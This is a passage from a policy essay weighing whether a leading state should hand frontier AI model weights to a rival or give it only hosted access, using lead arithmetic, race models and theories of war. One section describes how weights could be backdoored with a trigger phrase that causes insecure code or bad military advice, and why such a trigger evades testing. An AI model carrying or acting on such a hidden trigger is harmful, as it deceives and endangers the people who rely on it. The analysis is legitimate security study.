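Sending an older model reduces the lead much less. If the leader finished the model four months before the transfer, the gap starts at four months and takes another four months to return to eight. Over those first eight months after the transfer, the gap averages seven months, so the leader loses an average of one month of lead instead of four. A model that was already eight months old wouldn't reduce the gap at all, because the recipient could match it without help.

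The assumption that the recipient leaves the model alone favors the leader. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 suggests that a capable developer would start improving the model immediately. If the recipient improves it at half the leader's pace, the gap grows by only half a month each month. The gap then averages two months over the first eight months and takes 16 months to return to eight months.

The model may also speed up the recipient's research on its own systems. This matters more in the long run because the recipient keeps the progress it makes. Suppose the recipient starts eight months behind and, without a transfer, would work at 0.8 of the leader's pace. After a year, the leader has made 12 months of progress and the recipient has made 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the gap has grown to 8 + 12 − 9.6 = 10.4 months.

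| Recipient's research pace over the year (leader's pace = 1) | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.8, without a transfer | 10.4 months |
| 0.8, with a transfer that doesn't speed up research | 10.4 months |
| 1.0, with a transfer | 8 months |
| 1.2, with a transfer | 5.6 months |

At a pace of 1.2, the recipient would catch up with the leader after 40 months. The transferred model alone is unlikely to be enough for this, because by then the leader would have much better models to speed up its own research.

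### A six-month pause

Now suppose the leader stops developing more capable models on the day of the transfer and spends six months on safety work. The recipient's developers, who normally work at the same pace as the leader's, don't pause.

Without a transfer, the leader's eight-month lead would fall to two months by the end of the pause, so the leader could pause and still stay narrowly ahead. With a transfer, the lead is zero from the first day. If the recipient never improves the model, the two countries stay level until the leader resumes work. If it improves the model at even a quarter of the leader's normal pace, it will be one and a half months ahead by the end of the pause.

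| What the leader does | Lead after the six-month pause |
|---|---|
| Shares nothing | 2 months |
| Transfers its best model, which the recipient doesn't improve | 0 |
| Transfers its best model, which the recipient improves at a quarter of the leader's normal pace | The recipient leads by 1.5 months |
| Transfers a four-month-old model | 2 months |
| Hosts its best model, then withdraws it during the pause after leaks worth one month | 1 month |

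Sharing the four-month-old model leaves the leader no worse off at the end of the pause than sharing nothing, because the recipient's own developers would have passed that model during the pause anyway. This is still true if the recipient improves the shared model at a quarter of the leader's pace. At half the leader's pace, the lead after the pause would be one month.

The effects continue after the leader resumes work. Even if the recipient's developers left the transferred model alone, they would have spent six months catching up by their own methods, so the leader's advantage would grow to only two months. If the model had sped up the recipient's research to 1.2 times the leader's normal pace, the recipient would overtake the leader about four months after the pause ended.

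If both countries stopped work for six months, the leader would keep its eight-month advantage in know-how and could rebuild its lead in models afterwards. But the rival could have cheated for months before a transfer without overtaking the leader, and a transfer would remove that margin.

### If the leader hosts the model instead

While a hosted deployment lasts, the recipient's officials can use the same model as the leader's officials, so there is no gap between what the two governments can use, just as after a transfer. Unlike a transfer, however, hosting lets the leader withdraw access. The recipient then falls back on its own models, improved by whatever it has distilled or learned.

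Suppose the two countries quarrel after two months, with no pause. If the leader had transferred the weights, its lead would be two months. If it had hosted the model and the recipient had gained one month from distillation, withdrawing access would restore a lead of seven months. After eight months, withdrawing the same model would achieve very little, because the recipient's own developers would have caught up with it. Withdrawing a model is therefore most effective soon after the leader first shares it. Regularly replacing the hosted model with newer ones would keep withdrawal effective, but it would also give the recipient more to distil.

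Hosted access also speeds up the recipient's research, and the leader can't take back the resulting progress. If six months of access raised the recipient's pace from 0.8 to 1.0 months of progress per month, its developers would finish 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months further ahead than they would have without it. The leader could stop the recipient from gaining any more by ending access. After a transfer, the recipient would keep the faster pace for as long as the leader's model was more useful for research than its own.

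The leader can also restrict how people use a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. If such limits worked, the recipient could use the model in its ministries without speeding up its AI research much.

### How much does a frontier model speed up research?

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI is becoming more valuable because the best models increasingly help build their successors. It also accuses Chinese laboratories of using American models to speed up their own research. If that is true, receiving the weights would add less, because the recipient already has some of the benefit.

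According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their 2025 monthly average. But looking for bugs suits AI unusually well, because the model can search a huge amount of code and people can check each result. AI research wouldn't necessarily speed up as much, since researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

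Those slower parts limit how much a faster model helps. Suppose a research project would take people 10 weeks, and a model can do three-fifths of the work. The recipient's own model does that part three times as fast as people could, and the leader's model does it six times as fast. The project would take 4 + 6/3 = 6 weeks with the recipient's model and 4 + 6/6 = 5 weeks with the leader's. Doubling the model's speed therefore makes the project only 20% faster.

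Raising the recipient's pace from 0.8 to 1.0 requires a 25% speed-up, slightly more than in this example. Raising it to 1.2 requires a 50% speed-up, which the same two models would produce only if AI could do about 86% of the work. A modest acceleration is therefore much more plausible than one that puts the recipient on course to overtake the leader, unless models can do nearly all of AI research.

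A shortage of chips also limits the acceleration, because the recipient could use the leader's model to design more experiments than it could run. The recipient might still benefit if using the model led to better experiments.

### The stolen weights in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. Agent-2 is good enough at research to triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms.

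In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. Tripling the pace of algorithmic work would double the pace of overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). If the recipient's previous model had already made its algorithmic work 1.5 times as fast, its overall pace would have been 1.25. Receiving Agent-2 would raise that to 2, if the recipient had enough chips to make full use of it. That is a 60% increase, compared with 50% in the simple model, where the pace rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

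But by March 2027 the leader, OpenBrain, has Agent-3, which makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast. By the same arithmetic, its overall progress would be 2.5 times as fast. The stolen model is out of date within weeks, although the rival is still far better off than it would have been without the theft.

The multipliers are forecasts, so the scenario isn't evidence that weights would have this effect. It mainly illustrates how a transfer could do more damage to the leader's position as AI takes over more of the research. If both countries were progressing at twice the old pace, an eight-month lead would contain as much progress as 16 months used to. A leader that gave it away would lose much more capability than it would have lost with an eight-month lead at the old pace.

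### Why close races are dangerous

Anthropic argues that a close race would make AI companies release models faster and with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman express a similar idea mathematically.

In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

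Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the laggard has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can expect a value of s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, or at most s − Δ from overtaking it. The laggard has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller, without provoking the laggard into cutting its own safety to win.

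With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. If a transfer halves the lead to 0.3, the leader can choose only 0.375, and the risk rises to 62.5%. If the accompanying settlement also halved enmity to 0.4, the leader could go back to 0.75. In this model, a transfer does no harm if it reduces enmity by at least the same proportion as it reduces the lead. But if a transfer removes the lead completely, the safety level falls to zero at any level of enmity above zero.

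Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A transfer gives both sides some of this information. The recipient learns how good the leader's model is, and the leader learns that the recipient has a model at least that good.

The model assumes a single race that one team wins outright. Anthropic rejects that assumption for the competition between the United States and China, which it expects to continue without a finish line. If neither country can win outright, falling behind for a few months matters less, so both have less reason to cut safety work to avoid it.

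### When catching up lowers the risk

A closer race isn't always more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine conditions under which a laggard's progress reduces the overall risk. A state that is far behind may have no chance of winning unless it abandons most of its safety work. If it catches up a little, it can compete while keeping more of that work. But the leader then has less room for safety, so the total effect depends on which of them changes its behaviour more.

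Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has an 80% chance of winning and would then run a 5% risk of disaster. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning, but only by accepting a 60% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. If a transfer gave them equal chances and each then accepted a 15% risk, the total would fall slightly, to 15%. If each accepted 30%, it would nearly double. In this example, a transfer that makes the leader more reckless has to make the laggard much more careful to keep the total risk from rising.

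A transfer to China seems unlikely to bring this benefit. China's best models are only months behind, so its developers don't need to take desperate risks to stay competitive. They also seem to do less safety work than American developers, for reasons that may have little to do with the size of the gap. Anthropic's essay reports that as of last year only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

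Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and some of them may run tests that they don't publish. But if their safety work is as limited as it appears, a transfer that only narrowed the gap would make the less careful side more likely to reach a dangerous capability first. The leader would need the recipient to commit to safer development as part of the deal, and if the recipient broke that commitment, the leader would already have given up the margin that protected it.

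## When could handing over the weights still be the better choice?

Handing over the weights could still be the better choice, even though it shrinks the leader's lead, if the rival would accept nothing less and having no agreement would be worse than the risk of the rival breaking one. The rival might well reject access that the leader can withdraw, because it would have to trust a state that may soon become much stronger to keep providing it.

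### Why a rival may refuse access it could lose

No court can force two powerful states to keep a bargain. Even if both prefer a deal to a conflict, they may fail to agree because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain preventive war. A state that is losing ground may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once the other side is stronger. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise.

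Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a simple condition under which a declining state does better by fighting now, assuming both states care about the long run. If the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction d of what they are disputing, the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would win a war today half the time and that war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. The rival could expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the total, from fighting now. If new AI raised the leader's chance of winning to 90%, the leader could expect 72% from a war and would demand at least that much in peace. That would leave the rival at most 28%, so it would rather fight now. If the leader shared enough AI to limit its own chance of winning to 60%, it could demand only 48%, and the rival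 would prefer peace because it would keep 52%.

Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that won territory sometimes let its neighbours make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. Handing over model weights could serve the same purpose, and weights are much easier to transfer than territory.

Hosted access is less reassuring to a rival than having the weights, because the leader could withdraw it once it no longer needed the rival's cooperation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that benefits a state can revoke require more trust than those it can't. A leader can build trust by keeping its promises over many years, ratifying treaties or accepting international oversight. But these methods may stop working if advanced AI lets the leader break its promises without serious consequences. Other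 states that believe it can might refuse deals that would benefit them, even if they are wrong about what the leader's AI can do.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave America's allies a reason to worry about losing access to American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that even hosting on French soil would not stop Washington from cutting off American services, though it might help France negotiate.

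Some of these politicians also wanted support for European AI companies, so they had a reason to emphasise the danger. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also expected the episode to push countries towards open-weight models and models of their own. A British industry group had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If a suspension of less than three weeks had this effect on allies, a rival would have even more reason to doubt American promises of access.

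Beijing has considered similar restrictions itself. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. So Chinese officials would understand how easily a government can decide to cut off foreign access.

### What a permanent copy settles

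A rival that has the weights on its own machines no longer has to trust the leader to keep providing that model. But if the leader kept developing new models, it could regain its lead within months, and a rival that had feared falling behind would soon fear it again. The leader could ease that fear by promising to slow down or to send later models, but it could break either promise.

The leader would also have to worry that the rival might break its promises, because it could not then withdraw the model. Fearon describes a similar problem with concessions of strategic territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Frontier weights would also strengthen the rival in its next dispute with the leader, and the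 rival could not credibly promise not to use that advantage.

In the model Powell examines, states can trade territory that affects military strength without going to war, as long as small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. A large jump in that balance can cause war. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, a jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. A leading state could therefore reduce the danger by sending an old or narrow AI model, which would change the balance less than its best general model.

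The leader could also ask for collateral in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that states could place something valuable, such as a large sum of money, with a neutral party and lose it if they broke the agreement. But a deposit would have to be very large to match the value of a frontier model. The essay also warns that states may speed up their AI programmes if they expect others to pay them to slow down.

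### Why the rival may distrust the weights too

A rival that accepted the weights would be relying on a file that a competitor had prepared. The leader could have trained the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input, and then to write insecure code or give bad military advice.

Ordinary testing would probably miss such a trigger. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, about the size of K3's, allows roughly 10^26 five-token phrases. Trying a million every second would take more than three trillion years. The rival could search more efficiently by studying the model's internal activity or comparing its answers with those of other models, but it could not be sure it had found every trigger.

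Retraining might not remove the trigger either, just as it failed to remove the hidden ownership marks in robot-control models. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how reckless its own model, Mythos 5, could be, so a recipient could also miss a serious problem that the developer has tried to hide.

Hosted access doesn't solve this problem, since the leader could change a hosted model at any time. With its own copy, the rival can at least study a fixed file for as long as it likes and run the model offline. Running it offline would stop the model from sending secrets abroad, but not from planting flaws in software that the rival then used elsewhere.

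A rival that feared a hidden flaw in the weights might use the model for paperwork and keep it away from weapons and intelligence. The weights would then be worth less to it, and it would probably offer less restraint in exchange. The leader could offer some reassurance by using the same file in its own ministries. The two governments could compare checksums to confirm that their copies matched, and a hidden flaw would then also endanger the leader if the rival discovered how to trigger it. But the leader could not then remove dangerous knowledge from only the rival's copy.

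### Why paying a rival not to race can fail

Money might seem a safer thing to offer than weights. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine when payments would work and when a leader would do better to share technology. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and the same things happen in every round:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
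2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery might turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gets a lasting benefit and the loser pays a lasting cost.
4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge can share some of it.

Both states also benefit from ordinary discoveries along the way, and a state benefits most from those the other doesn't have.

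A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail too, because the laggard falls further behind while it does no research. If the laggard would give up the race once it was five discoveries behind, the leader would have no reason to keep paying at that point. When the laggard is four behind, it expects the payments to stop soon, so it starts racing again while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two never make the deal.

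Regular payments can still work in some versions of the model. If discoveries are rare, for example, the laggard may expect to receive money for so long that it has no reason to restart. Payments sometimes work where sharing technology doesn't. The reverse is true when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

In the sharing deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing.

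Whether both states would accept a deal may depend on the size of the gap between them. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing and may prefer not to share, while a laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning and may prefer to race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. The laggard would rather race when the gap is one, and the leader would rather race when it is three or more.

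The gap doesn't always need to be in the middle. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth a lot, the two states race whatever the gap. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier because the leader is more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader no longer wanted to share, whatever the gap.

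*The IAEA Solution* also models a case in which the leader can't see whether the laggard is cheating by doing secret research. Sharing still works for some parameter values, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very damaging, because the laggard then has little to gain from cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them, and those with advanced nuclear industries agreed to share civilian technology. The first American and Soviet drafts did not offer to share technology. The two governments added the offer after other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade.

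The historian Dane Swango disputes this interpretation, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite also found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

The treaty is also a weak precedent for sharing frontier weights, because its members shared reactor technology and kept their bomb designs secret. A leader can't separate the peaceful and military uses of a general AI model in this way, except perhaps by removing some narrow kinds of knowledge.

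### Is a weight transfer a payment or a way of sharing discoveries?

Handing over the weights all at once is like making a single large payment, because the leader then has nothing left to withhold if the rival breaks the deal. The rival can also use the model directly in its own AI research, which makes the transfer worse than a payment in that respect. If the leader sends its best model, the gap between the two countries' models also closes, perhaps enough that the rival would rather race than cooperate.

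A series of transfers would be closer to Stafford and Trager's sharing deal. The leader could send each model only after finishing a better one, while the rival stopped its own frontier development. The rival would keep every model it had received, but the leader could withhold the next one if the rival broke the agreement. The leader might lose little. In the earlier example of a six-month pause, sending a four-month-old model left it no worse off by the end of the pause.

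In Stafford and Trager's model, though, the leader shares knowledge, which keeps the laggard able to race. A rival would learn much less from weights about how to train a successor. If it relied on the leader's models for several years, it might lose its best engineers and fall too far behind to threaten a new race. The leader could then stop sending models, just as it could stop paying money.

The rival could protect itself by keeping a smaller research programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly proposes that China could halt its frontier work without dismantling its programme. The leader might dislike the rival keeping trained staff and a fairly recent model, but the rival's ability to restart would give the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

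Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a laggard could be compensated with API access as well as money. This would have much the same weakness as regular payments. The rival could learn something through distillation but might still fall behind in know-how and then lose its access.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley, and might learn in a few years that the valley is more valuable than it thought. If it builds now, it can't act on what it learns, but it can still build later if it waits. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". A state that transfers weights gives up the option value it would keep by starting with hosted access.

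In this invented example, transferring the weights at once is worth +10 to the leader if the rival keeps the deal and −30 if it doesn't. The leader could instead host the model first and transfer the weights later if the rival has earned its trust. This is worth +9 if the rival keeps the deal, because the transfer is delayed. If the rival breaks the deal, the leader loses only 5, because it can end access before the rival gets the weights.

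Let p be the chance that the rival keeps the deal. Transferring the weights at once has an expected value of 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30, and hosting them first has an expected value of 9p − 5(1 − p) = 14p − 5. If p is 80%, transferring at once is worth 2 and hosting first is worth 6.2. Transferring at once is better only if 40p − 30 > 14p − 5, which means p must exceed 25/26, or about 96%.

If the rival refuses hosted access, the leader has to compare a transfer with having no deal.

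| Alternative to transferring at once | Value of the alternative | Chance of compliance above which transfer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Host first, transfer later if the rival earns it | +9 or −5 | About 96% |
| No deal, and nothing bad follows | 0 | 75% |
| No deal, and a dangerous race follows | −10 | 50% |

If hosting is impossible, the chance of compliance needed to justify handing over the weights falls from 96% to 75% or less. A rival that wants the weights therefore has good reason to reject hosted access even if it would eventually accept it, so the leader should find out whether the refusal is serious.

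These thresholds also depend on how bad a broken deal would be. If it scored −100 for the leader instead of −30, for example because the model could help someone start a pandemic, a transfer would need a 91% chance of compliance to be better than no deal scored at 0. If no deal scored −10, the transfer would need an 82% chance.

The example assumes that a trial period reveals whether the rival can be trusted. A rival that plans to cheat might behave well until it gets the weights. If half of such rivals did this, a leader that hosted first would lose an average of 17.5 points when the rival broke the deal, and the threshold for transferring at once would fall from 96% to about 93%. If all of them did it, the leader would learn nothing from the trial and would do better to transfer at once than after a trial. But it could still keep hosting and never send the weights.

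Whether the leader offers hosted access or the weights may also affect how likely the rival is to comply. Suppose the rival had only a 60% chance of keeping a deal based on hosted access, because it expected the leader to withdraw the model. Hosting would then be worth 3.4 points, and transferring the weights would be better if it raised the chance of compliance above about 84%. But a transfer might instead lower that chance, since the rival would no longer risk losing the model by cheating.

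A leader would need good evidence to be even 75% confident in a rival, and the United States and China have little record of keeping AI agreements with each other. Their first official dialogue on AI, in 2024, went poorly, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The analysis argues that Washington should reject any offer to ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Chips and weights are different, but trading weights for similar commitments would require at least as much confidence that China would keep them.

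### When the rival has nearly caught up

The leader loses less from a transfer when the rival is about to build an equally good model. But the rival also gains less from the weights, so it is unlikely to give up much for them. In Stafford and Trager's model, a rival close behind may also prefer to race.

The leader may do more good by sharing ways to make models safer. A separate piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which the United States would probably want even an adversary to use. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a regular dialogue in which both countries share how they test for particular dangers and reduce them. The leader couldn't take back this knowledge either, but would have little reason to want to.

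### Narrow models for defence

The argument for a transfer is much stronger if the model does one useful job and can't do much harm. A model that detects new diseases in sewage samples could help a rival contain an outbreak before it reached the leading state, which would lose little by being unable to take the model back. Similarly, the United States shared basic nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because an accidental explosion in either country could have endangered both.

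But a defensive purpose doesn't always make a model safe to share. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that better missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence, because a state that expects to block retaliation has less reason not to attack. A model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers. The leader could keep such a model's weights and give the rival only the list of flaws, as in the proposal to test Chinese companies' code with Mythos.

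A disease detector is also unlikely to persuade a major power to stop building frontier AI. The leading country might share the detector anyway, because both countries would benefit even without an agreement.

### When the alternative is sabotage or war

A rival might attack the leader's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions this possibility for China and the United States. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to argue that the risk of war is significant before one state develops superintelligence.

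Powell's condition suggests that a deliberate all-out war is less likely if it would be extremely destructive. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in the chance of winning is large enough to make fighting worthwhile, and a nuclear war could easily be that destructive. Sabotage would destroy much less, so it seems more plausible, though it could escalate. The condition fits sabotage less well because it assumes that one fight settles the dispute permanently, whereas the leader could rebuild its data centres after an attack.

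If the danger is real, a transfer can be the better choice even when the rival is far from trustworthy. In the worked example, setting the value of no deal at −10 reduced the required chance of compliance to 50%. If no deal were as bad as a broken deal, at −30, a transfer would be better at any chance of compliance above zero.

But the leader would struggle to judge the danger. Fearon's other explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. A rival that wanted the weights would have reason to threaten sabotage whether or not it meant to follow through. If the leader gave in once, the rival might make the same threat before the next model.

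The leader might also be able to reduce the rival's fear by slowing its own development. This would reduce the expected shift in power that, under Powell's condition, gives the rival a reason to attack. The rival would need some way to check that the leader had really slowed down, perhaps through inspections of its largest data centres. If the two states could arrange that in time, slowing down would usually be better than a transfer, because the leader could reverse it by resuming work if the rival broke its side of the agreement.

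### When one state would hold too much power

A transfer could also be justified by its benefit to the world rather than to the leader. A government with far better AI than everyone else might dominate other countries, or its own citizens might be unable to restrain it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions sharing power as a possible way to prevent such dangerous concentrations of power. A copy held permanently by another state would limit the leader's power more reliably than access the leader controlled.

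Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, told Fortune that no country should be able to use technology to dominate the others. Giving the weights to one rival would be a poor way to prevent that. Nolan reports that Bengio also warned against a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world", which a transfer from the United States to China could help create. The transfer might also strengthen the Chinese government's control over its population, since Chinese agencies have already used Claude for surveillance.

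Spreading advanced AI among several countries would address Bengio's concern better. After the June suspension, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the European Union to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. If the leader shared its weights with such a group, neither the leader nor its main rival would control all the strongest models. But each additional copy would be another target for thieves, so the rival might get the weights anyway.

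The leader could also limit its own power without handing over the weights. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests giving other states a say in how the leader tests, trains and uses its most advanced models, and counts a veto over important decisions as a form of power-sharing. A veto would be easier to reverse than a transfer. But a leader that became strong enough could ignore it, so a rival without its own copy of the weights might not value it much.
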